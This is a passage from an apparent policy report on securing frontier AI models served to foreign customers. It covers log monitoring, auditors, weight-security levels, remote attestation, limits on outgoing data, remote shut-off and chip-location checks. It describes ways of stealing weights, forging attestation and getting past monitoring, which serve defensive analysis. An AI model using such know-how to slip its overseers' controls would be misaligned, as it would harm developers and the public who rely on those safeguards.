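Other sources have revealed some of what developers missed. The agencies traced the copying back to late 2024, over a year before Anthropic's public accusations. Three of the six companies they named (Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI) were not in Anthropic's February report. Anthropic may not have caught these three by then or may have chosen not to name them, or they may have been copying other developers' models. The researchers who studied unofficial resellers could still buy access to what appeared to be real OpenAI and Google models in 2025, so those resellers had either escaped detection or replaced the accounts they lost.

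### Customers who won't share their logs

Detecting misuse and copying depends on logs, the records of what customers asked and what the model answered. A foreign bank's logs may contain its clients' finances. If a defence ministry uses a model to find weaknesses in its own network, the logs will list those weaknesses, which would be valuable to an attacker.

Storing the logs in the customer's own country doesn't fully solve this. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets American authorities with a warrant demand data that an American company controls, even if it is stored abroad. Anthropic's promise to share misuse patterns with the US government will not reassure a cautious foreign government either. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a review of ways to govern AI while it is in use, notes that monitoring individual requests raises sharper privacy problems than monitoring how a company trains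 a model, and that the law in this area lags behind the technology.

There are several possible compromises, and they leave the developer able to check different things:

| Arrangement | What the developer can verify | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps logs for a limited time | Everything an account did in that period | Slow campaigns, and old misuse that nobody recognised at the time |
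| The customer stores the logs | That the stored copy is complete and unaltered, if the developer has kept a way to check | What an alarm was about, if the customer won't open the log |
| Software reviews requests and nobody reads them | That every request went through the checks | Whether an alarm is true |
| The customer's own state monitors use | How the state responds to test cases | Misuse by that state |
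| An outside auditor reads the logs | The auditor's findings | Anything outside the auditor's remit |

Limited retention is the simplest option, and Anthropic already uses it for vetted cybersecurity customers, whose data it normally keeps for 30 days. That is long enough to investigate most alarms, but it works less well against a customer who copies a model through requests spread over a year, unless the developer keeps a summary of each account's request volume and timing after deleting the text.

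If the customer stores the logs, the developer needs to be able to check that nobody has edited them. This is fairly easy if the developer or a cloud partner runs the model. Before handing over each exchange, that company can compute and keep a cryptographic hash of it, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters a single letter. The hashes reveal almost nothing about what was said, but they make any later change to the log detectable. Anthropic's planned option for customers to store their own prompts and answers is a step in this direction.

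Automated review protects privacy best if no person ever sees the text, but then the developer has to act on alarms without checking them, and most are false. It would be better for software to read everything and a person to read only what it flags. That would still expose 10,000 innocent customers among 10 million accounts, but only about one among 1,000 verified organisations. The more sensitive detector would expose about 50 of those organisations, so a developer that wants to catch more misuse has to read more innocent customers' conversations.

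A government might offer to have its cybersecurity agency do the monitoring. The agency would know local organisations better than an American company does, and the logs would stay in the country. The developer could test the agency as researchers tested company providers, by having approved testers send suspicious requests and checking whether the agency reports them. A good record would be evidence of how well the agency watches banks and hospitals, but not of how it would treat its own country's spies.

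Ansari's technical review of 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and controlling a model in use finds a similar limit. The basic technology for 15 of them was already in commercial service, but that readiness holds when the organisation running the model cooperates and the user has low or moderate skill. Ansari rates none of the 20 as adequate when a capable state runs the model and wants to cheat. These are one researcher's ratings, although a second person who rated seven of the mechanisms agreed on five and was one step more pessimistic on the other two.

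### Outside auditors

An independent auditor could read the logs without handing them to either government. The nearest working examples are the embedded assessors that American developers began admitting in late 2026. In October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access much like an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organizations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

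These assessors examine the developer rather than its customers. They could still help a foreign bank, which cannot check for itself that an American company deletes its logs after 30 days or keeps staff from browsing them. An assessor could confirm this if the agreed scope included it. To reassure the developer about the bank, the two sides would need someone they both trust to read flagged conversations at the bank and report only whether those conversations broke the rules.

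Such an auditor would be a security risk too. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on workshops with developers, evaluators and security specialists to list the dangers of letting outsiders test a model. Three of them apply equally to someone who reads a bank's logs: accidental exposure, stolen login details and access that continues after the job is over. The report's remedies also apply. The auditor should see only what the task requires, hold as little data as possible and lose access on a fixed date.

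Someone would also have to decide who is fit to audit. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that the three companies are exploring a self-regulatory body modelled on the one that oversees American brokers. Such a body could license auditors and set common rules for what they may see. Foreign customers would have more reason to trust it if their own regulators had a say, since a panel chosen entirely by American companies would leave them with much the same worry as before.

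## Protecting a model that runs in another country's data centre

Monitoring works while the developer, or a company it trusts, runs the model. Someone who steals the weights can run them with no classifiers or logs, and the developer can't take the copy back. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) identifies one clear leak of a leading model and a second, more debatable one. Meta shared LLaMA with approved researchers in February 2023, and the weights were on a public forum about a week later. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a model. In both cases the weights apparently got out through people the developers had approved, not through a break-in. Leaks by approved people are also a large part of the worry about hosting a model abroad.

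### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed about 30 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking passwords to bribing staff and seizing the site with soldiers. It then described five security levels, each meant to stop a stronger kind of attacker:

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encryption, access logs, multi-factor login |
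| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Weights kept only on servers, hardware keys for login |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Background checks, software that lets staff use the weights without copying them |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, confidential computing, a hardware limit on outgoing data |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

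RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Its experts largely agreed about the first two levels and much less about the last two. Some thought SL3 would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state's top-priority operation. RAND offers the measures as guidance, so a site can't formally pass or fail, and a developer and a host that agree on "SL4" still have to define it in writing.

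SL4 is probably the highest security level that matters for selling to foreign customers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026), a draft from an industry task force, proposes cutting the protected network off from all outside networks. It is intended for a laboratory that is automating its own research, rather than a company answering customers' requests. RAND suspects that standard cloud service can't reach even SL4, partly because the developer's machines need at least a separate room. If so, renting ordinary capacity in a foreign cloud region would fall short.

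### Where developers stood in 2026

Developers publish the security levels they aim for, but *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights published by FAR.AI, points out that the levels they have reached are not public.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends a minimum security level for each dangerous ability. For models that could greatly help with cyberattacks, it recommends "Security Level 2+", which is SL2 with extra protection against insiders and well-funded non-state attackers. Google accepts that states might want to steal such a model, but expects automated defences to limit the damage and thinks stronger security would slow innovation too much. It recommends SL3 for models that substantially speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could replace a whole team of its researchers. These recommendations are for the entire industry, and Google says its own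 security may often exceed them.

Anthropic adopted a standard in May 2025 that protects model weights against non-state attackers. It includes limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must authorise sensitive actions. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the third version of the company's safety policy now requires it to protect against insiders. The policy also recommends that the whole industry guard against insiders up to and including the chief executive, and names SL4 as the security level. In April 2026 Anthropic admitted that it had found errors in its processes, including security ones, while developing Mythos Preview. It didn't think the errors posed significant risks at that model's level of ability, but wrote that the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models.

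A host that met SL4 would therefore exceed Google's recommended minimum for a model with dangerous cyber abilities. A developer could still have good reason to ask for SL4. At home, the developer controls the building and can usually count on the local police. Abroad, it may have neither advantage, and the most capable attacker may be the government that licenses the site.

### How hosting attestation works

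Confidential computing keeps data encrypted and isolated while a computer processes it, so that even the machine's operator can't read the data. Remote attestation lets a distant party check that this protection is switched on. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was a strategic next step for protecting model weights, though in 2024 it was not ready for everyday use on AI chips.

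Suppose a developer wants to serve a Portuguese ministry from a data centre in Lisbon. It encrypts the weights before sending them, so the data centre receives a file that it can store but not use. The developer then releases the decryption key only after these steps:

1. The chip's manufacturer has already put a secret key into the chip at the factory. It has also issued a certificate that lets anyone recognise signatures made with that key.
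2. When the machine starts, the chip measures the software by computing a hash of it, which would reveal any change.
3. The developer sends the chip a random number. The chip returns a signed report that contains the random number, the hash, its security settings and a new public key, whose secret half stays inside the protected area.
4. The developer checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, makes sure that the manufacturer hasn't revoked the chip's key, and compares the hash with its list of approved software. The random number shows that nobody is replaying an old report.
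5. If everything matches, the developer encrypts the decryption key with the new public key and sends it. Only the protected area can open it. The chip decrypts the weights there and starts to answer requests.

A valid report states that certain software was running in protected mode. It proves that someone signed this statement with a genuine manufacturer's key after the developer sent its random number. If that key has never left the chip and the chip works as designed, the statement is true. The developer then knows which software has the weights, and that the data centre's staff can't simply read them from memory.

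How much protection hosting attestation gives depends on the approved software. RAND wants the software only to decrypt the weights, run the model and send out the answer, and wants someone to audit it first. The approved package can also include the developer's safety classifiers, which the host then can't remove without changing the hash and losing the key. It can leave out any way to retrain the model, since retraining can remove the model's built-in safeguards, as Ansari notes. Hosting attestation can therefore reduce misuse as well as theft.

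The customer can use the same report to check that the software doesn't copy requests to the developer, instead of taking the developer's word for it. The ministry's own experts would inspect the software and confirm that it produces the hash in the report. Few customers could do this alone, so they would probably need an auditor whom both sides accept.

A frontier model is too large for one chip, so the developer has to check every chip that handles the weights, and the chips have to encrypt the data they send one another. Otherwise someone could read the data from the cables between them. Thiergart and colleagues require this encryption, along with tests on a sample of new chips to confirm that they refuse unsigned software and keep the host computer out of their memory.

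### What a valid report leaves open

The report covers the software on a chip at one moment. Several things can go wrong while it still looks perfect:

| Problem | Why the report can still look valid | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| Physical tampering | The chip may keep signing normally, or a thief may sign with a key taken from it | Guards, seals, inspections, tamper-resistant chips |
| A dishonest insider at the developer | The insider can get harmful software onto the approved list | Staff vetting, approval by two people |
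| A flaw in the chip or software | The hash identifies the software but doesn't show that it is safe | Testing, prompt updates, refusing old versions |
| Bad conduct by the operator | The hash doesn't show who sends requests or what they do with the answers | Customer checks and monitoring |
| An order from the host state | Officials can compel staff or seize the machines without changing the software | A government agreement, and the power to withhold the key |

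Since 2025, academic researchers have shown that people with physical access to a server can defeat the confidential computing of several major chipmakers, in some cases well enough to forge attestation reports. Intel and AMD replied that these products are not designed to resist such attacks. Thiergart and colleagues likewise found, in a March 2026 draft, that commercial makers' threat models exclude physical attacks.

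The makers' position is reasonable for a customer that rents machines from a large cloud company, since the cloud company guards the building and would lose a great deal by attacking its own customers. It is much less reassuring to a developer whose model sits in a building that a foreign government controls, because the developer needs protection from the people with physical access. RAND's version of SL4 requires confidential computing that resists physical attack, so today's products don't meet it without guards and inspectors.

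Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips to detect tampering, erase their secrets if necessary, and protect their own memory. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, some of the memory protection depends on the ordinary processor in the same machine, so a weakness in another company's processor can expose model weights on the Nvidia chip. New hardware security features take years to develop, and the task force is aiming for 2028 or 2029.

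Host governments are the hardest threat to protect against. RAND mostly assumes that a foreign state is trying to steal the weights secretly from abroad, but warns that protection is significantly harder in countries whose intelligence services have a record of using state power for cyber or physical operations at home. A host government may be able to order the data centre's guards to let its agents in. Ansari also treats the organisation running the model as a possible adversary that might undermine the attestation or lie about which model it is running.

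*AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that the highest level of security needs help that only governments can give, such as counterintelligence, and that companies can't conduct foreign relations by themselves. A host state's promise not to interfere therefore belongs in an agreement between governments.

### Regional processing is a different promise

Cloud customers can often choose the region that handles their requests, as Claude's customers can. A bank in Frankfurt that chooses the EU gets a promise about where its data goes. Neither the bank nor the developer can learn from that promise whether the machines encrypt the weights in memory, who may enter the building, or what software is running.

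Attestation does not show where a chip is. The chip's built-in key shows who made it, so genuine chips in Frankfurt and in another country can produce equally valid reports. A developer that cares about location needs a separate check for it.

Regional processing mainly helps customers whose regulators want data kept nearby, while attestation mainly helps the developer that owns the weights. A law requiring local processing may even make access worse, because the developer then has to put its weights in a new data centre before it has any evidence that they will be safe there.

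### Limiting how much data can leave

A model's weights are much larger than the answers it writes, so a data centre can send out plenty of answers through a connection far too slow for stealing the model.

Take a model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each. It occupies 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Over a connection that carries 10 gigabits a second, a thief could copy it in

8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000,000 = 800 seconds

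which is about 13 minutes. If the site can send only 4 gigabytes a day beyond its normal output, the same theft takes

1,000 ÷ 4 = 250 days

The extra time gives the defenders a chance to notice. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, use a simple formula for this. If the defenders have the same chance *p* of noticing the thief on each day, then the chance that a theft lasting *T* days succeeds is:

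(1 − p)ᵀ

With a 1% chance of detection each day, a 250-day theft would succeed about 8% of the time, but a ten-day theft would succeed about 90% of the time. Brown and colleagues also found that thieves could compress the weights enough to cut a theft from months to days. The 250 days in the example are therefore too optimistic, and the developer should base its limit on the size of the smallest useful copy of the model.

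RAND suggests a much stricter limit for SL4. Hardware would cap everything the protected machines send out, including normal answers, at perhaps 5% of the size of the weights per year. For the 1-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 137 megabytes a day, so sending out an uncompressed copy would take 20 years.

Such a tight limit restricts what the site can be used for. Brown and colleagues assume that a typical text user receives ten pages a day, with 500 words on each. At about six bytes a word, that is 30 kilobytes, so the site could serve roughly

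137,000,000 ÷ 30,000 ≈ 4,600 users

if it didn't compress the text. This might be enough for a ministry or a medium-sized bank, but not for a national chatbot, and images or video would use up the allowance much faster. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's written reasoning from answers before they leave, which would stretch it further. RAND says that the 5% figure needs more research. Its experts argued heatedly about the whole idea, some calling it incredibly useful and others saying that it wouldn't work and would badly hamper legitimate use.

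At least one developer, Anthropic, limits outgoing data. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends combining such limits with a rule that every message leaving the server must match a request that came in. A thief inside the system then also needs an account outside it, which customer checks may expose.

Developers could also compare the answers that leave the site with what the model should have produced. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) tests a way to do this after every answer while keeping the total chance of a false alarm below a chosen level. In tests on four models, the method quickly caught cruder attempts to hide data in the answers, but missed some slow, well-informed attempts within 250 responses. It could slow the theft of a whole model, but it can't prevent the theft of small secrets such as a decryption key. The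 host already has the encrypted weights on its disks, so it would need only the key to read them. Limiting outgoing data won't stop the key from leaking, so the software has to keep it inside the protected area.

These limits also work much better against a hacker on the network than against the host. Brown and colleagues assume a thief who can't enter the building and plug in a portable drive, but the host's staff can do that. They may also be able to replace the device that enforces the limit or bypass it with another cable, so a foreign site needs someone to inspect its wiring.

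If a copy leaks, the developer can at least try to trace its source. Brown and colleagues recommend hiding a distinctive mark in each copy of the weights. They found such marks cheap to add and reasonably hard to remove. Mistral's leaked model carried a watermark of this kind. If each host's copy has a different mark, each host knows that a leak could be traced to it and so has a reason to watch its staff.

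### Closed models on disconnected and foreign sites

A few developers already let closed models run outside their own data centres. In May 2024 Microsoft announced it had put OpenAI's GPT-4 on an isolated network for American intelligence agencies, where the model could read files but not learn from them. In January 2025 OpenAI said it would put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. These cases show that models can be served on disconnected systems, but they provide little evidence about how secure a model would be with a foreign host, because both sites belong to institutions that already guard American secrets.

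In August 2025 Google made its Gemini models generally available on a version of Google Distributed Cloud that a customer can keep in its own building, with no connection to the internet or to Google. Google named government agencies in Singapore, the Japanese telecoms company KDDI, and the African cloud and security company Liquid C2 as early customers for Gemini on Distributed Cloud. Customers have to run the model on hardware and software that Google supports, including Nvidia chips with confidential computing, which is meant to protect both Google's model and the customer's prompts.

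Since the makers of confidential-computing hardware don't promise that it will resist physical attacks, Google presumably accepts some risk that a customer could obtain the weights. Google may rely on its contracts, its choice of customers, or the fact that a stolen model soon goes out of date. A country that wants to host a model on its territory should ask Google what it required of these customers, because they are the closest precedent. Anthropic has no equivalent, but the version of its safety policy in force in 2025 required it to document how a model would meet its security standard in a partner's data centre, even if the partner's safeguards were different.

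Disconnecting a site protects it against remote hackers but makes problems there slower to fix. When Anthropic trained a new classifier in June 2026 to block the jailbreak that had alarmed the US government, it could update its own servers at once. A disconnected copy would have kept the old classifier until someone brought the new one to the building. The developer also can't see how the customer uses a disconnected model unless the customer later hands over its logs. A developer may therefore be more willing to disconnect an older or less dangerous model than its newest one.

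### Vetting staff and inspecting the site

Someone still has to enter the data centre to replace broken machines. RAND's SL3 calls for background checks on all employees, and for screening every six months of those with access to the weights or other sensitive systems. At SL4, guards and digital systems should prevent any one or two people from reaching the protected machines without further approval.

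Thiergart and colleagues describe five tiers of staff clearance. The top tiers require interviews with both the staff member and their references. Only people in the highest tier may enter the most sensitive areas without an escort, and even they may not enter alone. The draft leaves open whether a private company can vet people well enough to stop a leading state, or whether it needs a government's help. Vetting is harder abroad, where the government with the relevant records may be the one the developer is worried about. A developer could send its own staff instead, but they would need visas and could face pressure from the host state.

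Contractors need the same attention. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's API and used models, including Mythos Preview, for unauthorised work. The route stayed open for several weeks before an outside tip alerted Anthropic, which contained the problem within 90 minutes. Nobody took any weights. But Anthropic had a large security team and strong reasons to guard that model, so a new data centre abroad should expect similar lapses.

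Staff can also learn the techniques behind a model and take that knowledge elsewhere. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that, unlike weights, these techniques are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that a short conversation or a glance at a screen can reveal some of them. Encrypting the weights doesn't stop the engineer who installs them from explaining how the model works. The developer should therefore tell the host's staff only what they need to keep the machines running.

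Inspectors can check much of what attestation misses. They can count the chips, look for broken seals and extra cables, compare the visitor log with camera footage, and try to remove test data to see whether anyone notices. RAND recommends this last test at SL4. An annual visit shows only that the site was in order that week, so for a valuable model the developer may want an inspector there permanently. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites American nuclear power plants, where the regulator has kept full-time resident inspectors since 1978. A resident inspector would cost little compared with a large data centre, but a host government may suspect a foreign inspector of spying.

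### Remote shut-off

The developer can make the decryption key expire, so the protected machines must request a new one at regular intervals. The developer can repeat the attestation at each request. If the site fails the check, or the host seizes the site, the developer withholds the new key and the approved software stops. At a disconnected site, someone would have to deliver each new key by hand.

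Shut-off works only on machines still controlled by the approved software. It can't disable a decrypted copy of the weights that a thief has already taken elsewhere. It is most useful against a customer that breaks the terms or a host state that seizes the building without extracting the weights.

For the host, the same feature means a hospital or ministry could lose its model because of a decision in another country. The June 2026 order cut off customers who had done nothing wrong. Hosting the weights abroad might make such an order easier to defend in court. Lawyers questioned whether letting foreigners use a model over the internet counts as an export, but a company that ships the weights abroad has clearly sent something to another country.

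How long each key lasts determines who bears the risk. If a key lasts 30 days and the developer renews it every week, the host always has at least 23 days of service left when renewals stop, which is longer than the 18 days the June order lasted. But a host that was misusing the model could also continue for 23 to 30 days after the last renewal. With a one-day key, the developer could stop misuse within a day, but the host would have at most a day to find a replacement.

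A contract could treat these cases differently. The developer might keep the right to stop service immediately if the site failed attestation or an inspector found tampering, but promise several weeks' notice before stopping for commercial reasons. The developer could also let the host keep an older, less dangerous model when withdrawing the newest one. The contract would not bind the US government, which could order the developer to break its promise. A host that can't tolerate that risk needs a second model ready to take over, preferably one whose weights it already has and can run without anyone's permission.

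## Tracking where AI chips are

The location of AI chips matters to a developer that hosts a model in a foreign data centre, because attestation doesn't show which country a chip is in. It also matters if the data centre needs an American export licence for its chips and the licence requires someone to track them. A developer that serves foreign customers from data centres at home doesn't need to know where other companies' chips are.

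However, chip tracking mainly addresses the US government's fear that chips sold to one country will end up in China. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek describe limited access to advanced chips as their main constraint. Chinese companies therefore have a strong reason to pay smugglers. A country that can account for its chips may be able to buy more and so have somewhere to host a model, but the developer still has to agree to send the model.

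### The evidence on smuggling

In May 2025 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told reporters there was "no evidence" that anyone was smuggling its AI chips to China (The Wire China, *To Track or Not to Track*). On 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first acknowledgement of smuggling to China. Huang maintained that Nvidia itself had obeyed the export rules.

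Much of the Senate hearing was about Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer based in Singapore. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), Megaspeed blocked some of Nvidia's attempts to inspect shipments. Nvidia says it has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and the Justice Department is investigating. A blocked inspection does not by itself prove smuggling, but it leaves the seller unable to say where the chips are.

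In March 2026, prosecutors charged three men affiliated with Super Micro, an American server maker, with conspiring to smuggle servers to China. The men allegedly filled a site with non-working replicas for inspectors to count in place of the real servers. During an inspection, one of them allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm. According to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*, the defendants also allegedly used hair dryers to remove labels and reattach them. The same month, prosecutors accused two Americans and a Chinese national of plotting to send China 600 restricted Nvidia chips worth $170 million.

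These cases don't give a reliable count of smuggled chips. The second one works out at about $283,000 a chip, which is roughly the price of a server holding eight chips, so the 600 items were probably servers. The first involved $2.5 billion of servers and other technology, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik, which was relaying NBC News. If all of that money went on eight-chip servers at the same price, it would have bought

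2,500,000,000 ÷ 283,000 × 8 ≈ 71,000 chips

This is a rough upper figure for one alleged scheme, since prosecutors may not be able to show that everything reached China. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a middle figure of 140,000. That range is so wide that smuggling could be either a minor or a major source of China's computing power.

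### Registers, seals and inspections

The simplest tool is a register that lists each chip's serial number, owner and approved location. TechSpot reported in 2025 that the Commerce Department's export control bureau had no information about where exported chips were. With a register, inspectors would at least know what to look for. But it contains only what people report, so someone also has to check it against the actual chips.

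Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rated several ways to do this. The ratings are the researchers' own judgements:

| Method | Effectiveness | How a smuggler might defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Checking export documents | Low | Forged papers, hidden company ownership |
| Visiting the site | High | Replica servers, false labels |
| Inspecting by video | Medium | A staged room or AI-generated video |
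| Asking for random chips back | High | A replica with the right serial number |
| Measuring signal delay | High | A stolen signing key, a hacked measuring server |

Because of the Super Micro case, Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to check the credentials of everyone who shows them around, test that the machines work, and look for signs that someone has moved the labels. A signature from a switched-on chip is stronger evidence than a serial number, which is only a sticker or a stored number.

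Random returns would spare the inspector the journey. Officials would pick serial numbers from the register and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate, using an established courier so that the owner couldn't quietly ship them from another country. If a data centre had secretly sold 10% of its chips, the chance that a request for 20 random chips would include at least one missing chip is:

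1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

If it had sold only 1%, the chance would be about 18%. Random returns are therefore good at exposing large-scale resale but poor at finding a few stolen chips. The embassies would need secure storage and trained staff, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

Tamper-evident seals help show whether anyone opened a server or rack between inspections. An inspector attaches a numbered seal, and anyone who opens the equipment has to break the seal or leave marks. A seal can't stop a theft or report one while it is happening. Repairs also break seals. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips in which the operator physically replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would break a seal for a legitimate repair almost once a week, so it would need a witness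 or a camera for each one.

### Measuring distance by signal delay

Location verification can check a chip far more often than an inspector can. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number to sign, as in remote attestation, and measures how long the signed reply takes to arrive. The signal has to cover the distance *d* twice and can't travel faster than light, so if the round trip takes a time *t* and the speed of light is *c*:

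d ≤ c·t/2

For a reply that takes 10 milliseconds, this gives

300,000 km per second × 0.010 seconds ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

Light travels about a third more slowly through optical fibre, so a chip connected only by fibre must be within about 1,000 km. The 1,500 km limit is safer because a dishonest host could send the signal part of the way by radio.

The host can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away, but it can't make the reply arrive sooner than light could carry it. A fast reply therefore proves that the chip is near, but a slow one could come from a chip in Shenzhen or from a chip that is where it should be, on a congested network.

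Avellar and Grunewald nevertheless warn that a smuggler could use private fibre lines to shorten the delay. This works if the landmark's owner estimates distance from ordinary internet speeds instead of the speed of light. Suppose the owner assumes that signals average a third of the speed of light, and so takes a 10-millisecond reply to mean the chip is at most 500 km away. A chip 900 km away on a straight private fibre could reply in 9 milliseconds and appear to be within that distance.

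The method also depends on the signing key staying inside the chip. If a thief extracts the key and puts it in a computer beside the landmark, that computer can answer while the chip runs in another country. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) tests one possible remedy, identifying a chip by its physical quirks as well as timing its replies. The researchers used 167 landmarks to locate an older Nvidia chip to within 270 km of its declared site, and they located a newer one to within 44 km. In the test of the older chip, they also rejected all 11 decoys.

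### Telling neighbouring countries apart

How much a reply proves depends on the distance to the place that the chip must not be in. The distances here are approximate:

| Landmark | Place to rule out | Distance | The reply must take less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Hainan, in southern China | 1,900 km | 12.7 milliseconds |
| Hanoi, Vietnam | The nearest part of China | 130 km | 0.9 milliseconds |
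| Central Singapore | Johor Bahru, Malaysia | 20 km | 0.13 milliseconds |

A landmark in Singapore can easily show that a nearby chip is not in Hainan. For a landmark in Hanoi to rule out China, the signal's round trip, the delay from network equipment and the time the chip takes to sign must together take less than a millisecond. The landmark's owner could subtract an allowance for signing, but each millisecond of allowance would let a cheat hide the chip up to 150 km farther away. This method cannot realistically distinguish Singapore from Johor Bahru.

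Each landmark's delay measurement places the chip within a circle around that landmark, so adding landmarks can narrow the area where the circles overlap and the chip must be. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) still treats these network measurements as insufficient on their own, and notes that chips near a border with a restricted country may need greater accuracy. The operator of a data centre in northern Vietnam, which borders China, would probably have to accept inspectors as well. So would any host whose agreement with a developer names a particular building, since delay measurements can't distinguish that building from its neighbours.

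A chip in a crate or a warehouse is switched off and can't reply, so a smuggler who diverts it in transit won't trigger an alarm until someone notices that it never came online. Chips in data centres that disconnect from the internet to protect a model's weights can't reply to outside landmarks either. These data centres could put a landmark inside the building, but the host would then have physical access to it.

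The technology is fairly cheap. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the landmarks. They think it could be in place in about a year, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) expected it to take two to four years and called the results relatively imprecise. Engineers have since built a rough prototype for Nvidia's H100 chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* relays a report that Google's parent, Alphabet, already tracks its own AI chips across its data centres.

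### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that customers install on their own machines to monitor their chips' performance and location. Avellar and Grunewald report that Nvidia is developing checks that estimate a chip's location from communication delays between the chip and Nvidia's servers, starting with its Blackwell chips. According to the investor site Parameter, Fleet Intelligence is voluntary and gives outsiders no way to intervene. It could help an honest data centre prove that its chips are where they should be, but a smuggler would not install it.

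The Chip Security Act would require some form of location checking for exported AI chips. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster were among those behind a matching House bill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the House bill unanimously in March 2026, and in June Huizenga offered a version as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

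The June text, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported data-centre chips. The department could accept any of these:

- regular audits or stocktakes at the approved site
- regular statements that every chip is accounted for, from an American company or another organisation that the department considers reliable
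- location verification by signal delay
- another method that gives significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip to a country of concern

The department could vary its requirements by region and company, and record each chip's location and current user. The second option favours American cloud companies. Microsoft could vouch for its own data centre in Kenya, but a Kenyan company would need the department to declare it reliable, or would have to accept audits or signal checks.

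Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that an earlier version of the bill called for "periodic" rather than random inspections. The June text uses the same word. An owner who knows the inspection date can borrow chips for the day, or set up replicas, as the Super Micro defendants allegedly did. The department could fix this in its rules by requiring that inspections come at short notice.

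Importing countries have more to gain from a less prominent provision, which would require the department to tell Congress within 210 days about any recommended changes to export rules that would allow more flexibility over where chips with these mechanisms can go. An earlier draft published by the U.S. House of Representatives went further and suggested that tracking could allow faster and larger shipments to more partner countries. Neither version guarantees a licence, so a country could install every check in the bill and still have to wait for the rules to change.

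Companies that make tracking technology also say the bill would help exports. Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China* quotes an NBC News report on a letter of support from six of them. The companies could be right that better checks would speed up approvals, but they would also profit from the requirement.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chipmakers, told Congress in March that the tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which cites MIT Technology Review. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond when the magazine asked about it, but the company's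 work on location checks makes Foster's account believable.

Cost to the government is a weak objection to tracking chips. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that Congress would need to approve about $12 million in spending through 2031, not including what chipmakers and data centres would spend.

The Chip Security Act was not yet law at the start of December 2026. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of chip bills that committee members want in the year-end defence package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Congress nearly always passes the defence bill, so the Act has a good chance of becoming law if it is in the final text.

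### The dispute over back doors

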